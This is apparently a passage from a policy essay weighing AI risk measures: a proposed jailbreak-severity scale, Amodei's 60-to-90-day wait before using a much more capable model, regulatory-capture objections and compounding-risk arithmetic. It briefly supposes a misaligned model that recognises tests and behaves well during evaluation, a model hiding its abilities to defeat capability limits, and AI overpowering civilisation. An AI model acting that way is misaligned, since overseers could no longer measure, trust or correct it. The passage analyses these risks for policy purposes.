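The Fable 5 dispute led to a proposal for a more precise trigger. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was drafting a shared scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because the industry had no agreed standard for judging which jailbreaks were urgent. An assessor would score each jailbreak separately on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, the criteria Anthropic had used to criticise the order.

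This applies the idea of marginal risk to a single flaw. It would let a company fix a minor jailbreak while leaving the model available, and save the emergency response for a severe one.

How serious a technique looks depends on how assessors combine its scores, and Anthropic's proposal gave no formula. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5, and Amazon's "fix this code" method gets 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 5 for each of the other two. The average is 3, which looks moderately serious. Multiplying the scores gives 25, which is 4% of the maximum of 625. Multiplying makes more sense here, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new does little harm even if everyone can use it.

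The scale could still produce a false sense of security. A score for capability gain reflects what someone has demonstrated so far, and Amazon's researchers had tried their method only on fairly easy code. The developer would also be scoring a flaw in its own product and would have an obvious interest in a low score. Anthropic promises to start work on a fix immediately for the most severe class, but its example of that class is a jailbreak that is already devastating power grids or banks. Waiting for damage would be disastrous if a jailbreak helped people make biological weapons, so in such cases the scale would need to give much more weight to what the model might be able to do.

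### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 combine several of these methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the most advanced developers to slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law he proposes. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a model or using it internally, allow outside testing, and give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

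The wait has an end date, but an agency could extend it, and work on safety would be exempt. It is also less costly than it sounds, because people and older models would carry on with the research. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the work by

*W*(1 − 1/*s*).

For a 90-day wait, the delay is 15 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research 10 times as fast. The delay grows with the AI's actual effect on research, and nobody has to predict that effect in advance. This is an advantage over a fixed pause, which causes the same delay whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

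A wait is useful only if people learn something during it. A misaligned model that can recognise tests might behave well for 90 days, and METR's October review gives little reason to think Anthropic would catch it. Companies could also use the label "safety research" for work that makes AI more capable. Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary 14-day wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* says the wait is meant to act like the control rod in a nuclear reactor, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work is exempt.

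Independent evaluators could check this, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says AI companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that compulsory tests would change much unless failing one had consequences. Amodei's plan to let regulators block a model would create such a consequence, but he hasn't proposed values for the thresholds.

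The White House adviser David Sacks objects that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect large companies from competition. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big laboratories can absorb such fixed costs, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs burden small companies more if the rules apply to everyone. Compliance that costs £10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but twice the revenue of one that earns £5 million.

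However, Amodei would apply the law only to developers of the most advanced models, so most of the businesses Sacks mentions would be exempt. His objection still applies to a growing company, which would face the full cost just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Exempting small developers also has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would handle both problems better than one based on the size of the company. To keep testing affordable, regulators could start with a cheap test and require expensive ones only for models that do well on it.

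### One wrong guess

People who defend the strongest assumption object to all of these methods because if a planner relies on a limit to AI's abilities and is wrong even once, nobody may survive to correct the mistake. Small risks also add up. If each new generation of models has a 2% chance of having a fatal ability that the tests miss, the chance of disaster is 18% over ten generations and about 50% over 35. Even 20 generations without a disaster would show with 95% confidence only that the risk had been below about 14% per generation.

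Some researchers think the first fatal mistake could come soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as expecting that AI that had gone through a cycle of improving itself could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine notes that such an early date is unusual even among people who fear these risks. Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

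This reply is convincing for decisions about whether to build or run an AI that might be able to overpower everyone, but much less convincing for other decisions. A funder who wrongly believes that a patch will hold for five years loses some protection, but doesn't make a near-omnipotent AI any more likely. Planners who accept the reply could insist on the strongest assumption before a company trains a far more capable model, and still use triggers and expiry dates for ordinary releases.

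OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In an essay described in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they said that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If developers agreed to such a limit, defenders could plan on AI staying within it. But enforcing the agreement would require measuring each model's abilities, and a model that hid what it could do would defeat this limit as easily as any other trigger.
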